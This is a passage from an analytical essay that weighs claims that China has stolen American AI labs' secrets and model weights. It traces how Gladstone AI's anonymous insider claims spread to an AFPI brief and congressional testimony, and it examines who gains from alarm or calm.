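The date AI 2027 gives for the theft has not arrived, but an earlier part of its scenario is already due. In the scenario, in 2026 China sends all its new AI chips to one site, which has millions of them and about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Horinger is far smaller than that.

| Forecast | Due | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| American labs leak key breakthroughs to China (Aschenbrenner) | June 2026 | No public case | Unresolved |
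| American labs are years ahead if they keep their secrets (Aschenbrenner) | No date | They are months ahead | Wrong, unless the secrets leaked |
| China is stuck without American breakthroughs (Aschenbrenner) | No date | DeepSeek published its own route to reasoning models | Probably wrong |
| China builds a site with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power (AI 2027) | 2026 | Horinger is far smaller | Probably wrong about the date |
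| China steals the best American model's weights (AI 2027) | February 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

Aschenbrenner's main forecast is unresolved because a short lag is likely whether China stole the secrets or its researchers are good. Suppose someone thinks theft and no theft equally likely, and expects a short lag 90 per cent of the time after a theft and 70 per cent of the time without one. Seeing a short lag should raise their estimate of theft only from 50 to 56 per cent.

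He also didn't say what evidence would have proved him wrong. If China had fallen years behind, he could have said that the labs had tightened their security in time, as he had urged. Because China kept up, his supporters can say that the secrets leaked. He may have been right, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether he was.

China's progress since mid-2024 is slight evidence against the warnings. If major breakthroughs had leaked between mid-2024 and mid-2026, one might expect China to have noticeably narrowed the gap with American labs, yet most estimates of the gap in 2026 are close to the average since 2023. But American labs were adding chips much faster over those years, so stolen secrets might have kept China from falling further behind.

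AI 2027 will be easier to check against events. Before the theft in the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, which is close to the real gap today. If a Chinese developer suddenly caught up in early 2027, that would be some evidence for the story. If the gap stayed at seven months, a theft might still have happened, but without much effect on the race.

### What would tell the explanations apart

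The American labs' new defences against distillation offer a rough test of whether distillation or stolen secrets have kept China close. If distillation has, the gap should now grow, mostly in skills such as coding that Chinese companies copied heavily. Blocking accounts should make little difference if China has relied on stolen secrets instead. Ahmed forecasts a nine-month gap, but he attributes it to export controls as well as the distillation crackdown, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be a better test, because they all face the chip shortage. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba and MiniMax queried Claude far more than DeepSeek did, so they should slow down more if distillation has kept China close.

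Stolen methods are harder to detect. A lab could give an outside body a sealed, dated list of its secret methods. A few years later, that body could compare how soon each method appeared in China and at other American labs. If Chinese developers regularly used the methods first, without publishing any research leading up to them, theft would be the most likely explanation. A lab could also add a harmless but pointless step to a secret training recipe. If a Chinese model's published code contained the same step, that would be very hard to explain without theft.

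The best evidence would come from inside the Chinese companies. Records of failed experiments would show that their researchers had worked out a method themselves, and a message passing on an American lab's files would show that they had taken it from the lab. American intelligence agencies may already have some of this evidence. AFPI wants them to formally estimate how much China has gained from each type of theft. That estimate would be more useful than another measurement of the gap if the agencies published enough of it for outsiders to check.

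## Where the claims come from and who gains from them

The intelligence agencies have not published an estimate, so people who say that China has already stolen the labs' secrets rely heavily on Gladstone AI, the small firm run by Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Its reports make two of the most alarming claims in the debate: that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every frontier lab, and that foreign states regularly steal model weights.

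### Gladstone's two reports

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded in 2021 to write such reports and brief officials. Before the department invited bids, Jeremie Harris and Gladstone's then chief executive, Mark Beall, briefed the bureau that wanted the report.

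Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write in *Defense in Depth* that they spent thirteen months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people in government, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the labs. The cover states that their views are not those of the State Department or the US government. In the summary, they warn that the most advanced AI systems "could be stolen", and cite only an earlier document of their own for this claim.

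The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. The newspaper still called the Harrises "U.S. government-backed researchers". The government had paid for their report, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean it endorsed their findings.

The phrase fits the 2025 report even less well. Its title page has no State Department disclaimer, and Harris and Harris name no sponsor there or in their account of their methods. It is unclear who paid for the work, and the State Department's 2022 contract for the first report doesn't justify calling the second one government-sponsored.

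Most of the people Gladstone interviewed for the report are unnamed, for good reasons. A former researcher told Gladstone that labs were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many of Gladstone's earlier sources expected to lose their influence inside the labs if they went public.

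Anonymity makes it hard to tell how many sources there are. The claim that China has "severely penetrated" all the labs comes from one former defence official, who added that legislators would push for tighter controls if they understood how compromised the labs could be. Elsewhere in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, makes a very similar remark about one lab, and may or may not be the same person. Harris and Harris don't say whether the official had seen evidence of a break-in or was judging from general experience.

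The totals of 100 and 200 interviews cover the research as a whole and don't show how many people said that states had stolen weights. The people who talked to Gladstone were also not a random sample of lab staff. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the firm had become "a de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of worried researchers.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of a lab's 2,000 staff believe a state has stolen its weights, and that one in five of them talks to Gladstone but only one in a hundred of their colleagues does. Gladstone would then hear from 20 people who believe it and 19 who don't, so a view held by 5 per cent of the staff would seem to be held by about half. The worried staff may still be right, and Harris said they were often the most knowledgeable.

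Harris and Harris blacked out many passages, mostly about ways to attack data centres, but nothing in the paragraph about severe penetration. That paragraph contains only the official's judgement, though they may have left out evidence to protect a source.

They checked some other claims more carefully. When a researcher called a lab's chief executive a liar, they interviewed several more people who had dealt with him, and most broadly agreed. They also asked 12 current or former lab researchers about the danger of losing control of AI, and found no noticeable difference between the answers of those with a financial interest in the labs and those without, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They report no similar checks on the claims about theft.

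### How a joke reached Congress

One of Gladstone's sources, a researcher at an unnamed lab, said the staff had a running joke of calling themselves "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. The joke is evidence that people at one lab suspected spying, but not that any of them had seen it.

Harris and Harris printed the joke in April 2025. On 16 April 2026, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) used it in a policy brief to support its claim that "American insiders" suspected the Ding case was the tip of the iceberg, a phrase Aschenbrenner had used about Ding in 2024. AFPI described the joke as running "among researchers" without mentioning that it came from a single lab, so a reader could think it was common across the industry.

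Yusuf Mahmood, who wrote the brief, also told the joke in his testimony to the House Select Committee on China the same day. He correctly attributed it to researchers at one company, but in his version they joked that their employer "should call itself" the leading Chinese lab. He used it to illustrate his warning that American labs might be unwittingly building Beijing's military and surveillance capabilities. His footnote for the joke cites only Gladstone.

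### From "could be stolen" to "regularly stolen"

The claim about weights changed more as it spread. According to Perrigo, Gladstone wrote in March 2024 that attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already", unless the government helped to stop them, which left open whether any had succeeded. In April 2025, looking back on the same investigation, Harris and Harris wrote that lab insiders had said foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

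They did not explain the change. Perhaps some insiders had spoken in confidence and later let Gladstone use what they said. The links on the page with the claim include the Washington Times article that quotes Edouard Harris and a video on the channel of Joe Rogan, a podcaster who had interviewed the brothers. The brothers' own earlier statements can't confirm what the insiders told them.

In April 2026, AFPI wrote that insiders "reportedly believe" that states regularly steal frontier weights. "Believe" is more cautious than Gladstone's wording, but Mahmood dropped "reportedly" in his testimony. Both documents also changed the claim to the present tense, although Gladstone's investigation had ended in early 2024. Members of Congress were therefore hearing a claim at least two years old presented as current.

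| Step | The joke | The claim about weights | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's interviews, 2022 to early 2024 | One researcher describes it | Lab insiders say that states regularly steal weights | One for the joke; an unknown number for the weights |
| Gladstone's report, April 2025 | Attributed to one researcher | Attributed to "lab insiders" | None |
| AFPI's brief, 16 April 2026 | A joke "among researchers" | Insiders "reportedly believe" it | None |
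| Mahmood's testimony, the same day | A joke at one company | Insiders "believe" it | None |

A mistake in Mahmood's testimony also suggests that he relied on Gladstone for more than his footnotes show. He wrote that a group called "Diplomatic Specter" had sent the deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI, which he cited, calls the group SweetSpecter, as does AFPI's own brief. Harris and Harris had made the same mistake a year earlier, and he probably copied it from them.

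Repeating a claim without new evidence should not make anyone more confident in it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that states regularly steal weights, and that Gladstone would be four times as likely to report this if it were true as if it were false. After reading Gladstone's report, they should put the chance at 50 per cent. If AFPI and Mahmood had each found their own equally credible insiders, the chance would rise to 94 per cent. But both cite only Gladstone for the claim, so the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

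This problem does not affect everything in the two documents. Their evidence of distillation, for example, comes from several American companies, each describing its own customers.

### Who gains from alarm

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek contracts, lighter rules and public money. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The investigation does not examine whether China has stolen anything, but several of the same people and companies also warn about theft.

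Defence contractors stand to gain from these warnings. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive has also warned that China could come to own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

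Technology companies and investors have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill, which would have required safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, had claimed that year that China was downloading the labs' work every night. His firm was therefore warning that safety rules would put China ahead while he was saying that China already had everything the American labs knew.

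OpenAI's case is the most relevant to the warnings about theft. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The public had no way to check it, as with some claims about theft. OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the White House mention China more than 30 times and use it as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. In the same proposals, Lehane asked for intelligence about Chinese spying.

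Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Tarun Chhabra, who asked Congress for them on the company's behalf, is among the people Transformer links to the original 2022 controls. He was therefore defending a policy he had helped make as well as his employer's interests. But he supported export controls before he worked for Anthropic, so his job there can't be why he came to support them.

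Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which Transformer says now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Those investments gain value if people think AGI is close and America must build quickly. They gain much less if people think labs leak secrets, and he says he wrote his memo about OpenAI's security in 2023, before the fund existed. The fund is a better reason to question his forecasts of AGI than to question his account of lab security.

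Gladstone makes money by briefing the government about AI. Its 2024 report recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about the technology, as TIME points out. The 2025 report repeatedly offers further details in private briefings. Before the 2024 report came out, Beall left Gladstone to found a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money for political campaigns. The super PAC launched on the same day as the report and aimed to raise millions of dollars to get an AI safety law passed. Beall told VentureBeat that he had previously been head of AI policy at the Defense Department (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*).

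On the other hand, the 2024 report recommended that Congress ban the training of models using more than a certain amount of computing power. The Harrises had run an AI start-up, and the proposal was unlikely to win them many customers in the industry. This suggests that they were not motivated only by the prospect of more consulting work.

Government agencies can gain money and powers from these warnings. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials and contractors were warning about China. Mahmood argued in his testimony for government AI offices with more resources and influence. These offices could be worth having even if both of Gladstone's claims are wrong, because agencies would still have to deal with distillation and weak security.

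### Who gains from calm

Nvidia, whose chips are subject to export controls, calls the controls "misguided". It would probably sell more chips if Washington worried less about China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Transformer describes him as an investor in several American technology companies. Labs that need to reassure their customers also have a reason to play down their own weaknesses.

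Some sceptics have a personal or intellectual stake in the debate. Graylin spent decades helping American companies do business in China, the kind of work that a break between the two countries would damage. That work also gave him knowledge of Chinese companies that few people in Washington have. Jeffrey Ding bases his doubts on a theory he has spent years developing about how slowly technologies spread. Evidence that a stolen model could quickly change the balance of power would count against his research.

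Transformer also has a stake, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the reporter is a resident journalist. One of her co-authors on the paper behind the article has called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The reporter argues that Washington misunderstands China, because China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across the economy.

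If she is right, Beijing may have less reason to make frontier models a top target. But a public economic plan would not reveal what Chinese spies are looking for, and a government can want a stolen model for ordinary economic reasons.

The same foundation has funded both RAND, whose researchers judged that no lab could stop a determined state, and the Georgetown centre where Lohn and Toner work. Lohn and Toner take a more moderate view of China's motives and of distillation, so knowing who funded these researchers would not have helped anyone predict their conclusions.

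### How much a motive should count

A speaker's motive affects how strongly their warning counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim of theft has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the speaker would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were true but only 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 90 per cent. If the speaker profits from alarm and would give the warning 80 per cent of the time even if the claim were false, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

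In this example, the warning from someone who profits by it is almost no evidence of theft, but it never lowers the estimate below 50 per cent, because a reason to ignore a speaker is not evidence that the speaker is wrong. Several people who warned about the power grid in 2009 and 2010 had something to gain, yet Chinese hackers later got into American energy networks.

Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight, though they don't show that everything else the speaker says is true. Anthropic had little to gain commercially from conceding that the best state hackers could beat its defences. Transformer named its own main funder among the organisations that seem to have shaped the policy it criticises. Harris and Harris weakened their case by admitting that they did not know which Chinese companies had received the secrets.

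It also helps to separate a speaker's evidence from the policy they want, because a sceptic who dislikes the policy still has to answer the evidence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, the Harrises told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that officials with experience of China saw no prospect of a deal on AI under current conditions. Labenz accepted much of what they had found about weak security but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought America should avoid a national superintelligence project, because the compromises needed to secure one would be so damaging, and should try to rebuild trust with China.

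Gladstone could make its claim about stolen weights much easier to judge without naming anyone. It could publish how many insiders described thefts and how many of them had seen the logs or investigated the loss themselves. It could also ask a congressional committee with security clearances to interview the insiders and report whether their accounts describe separate thefts or the same one.
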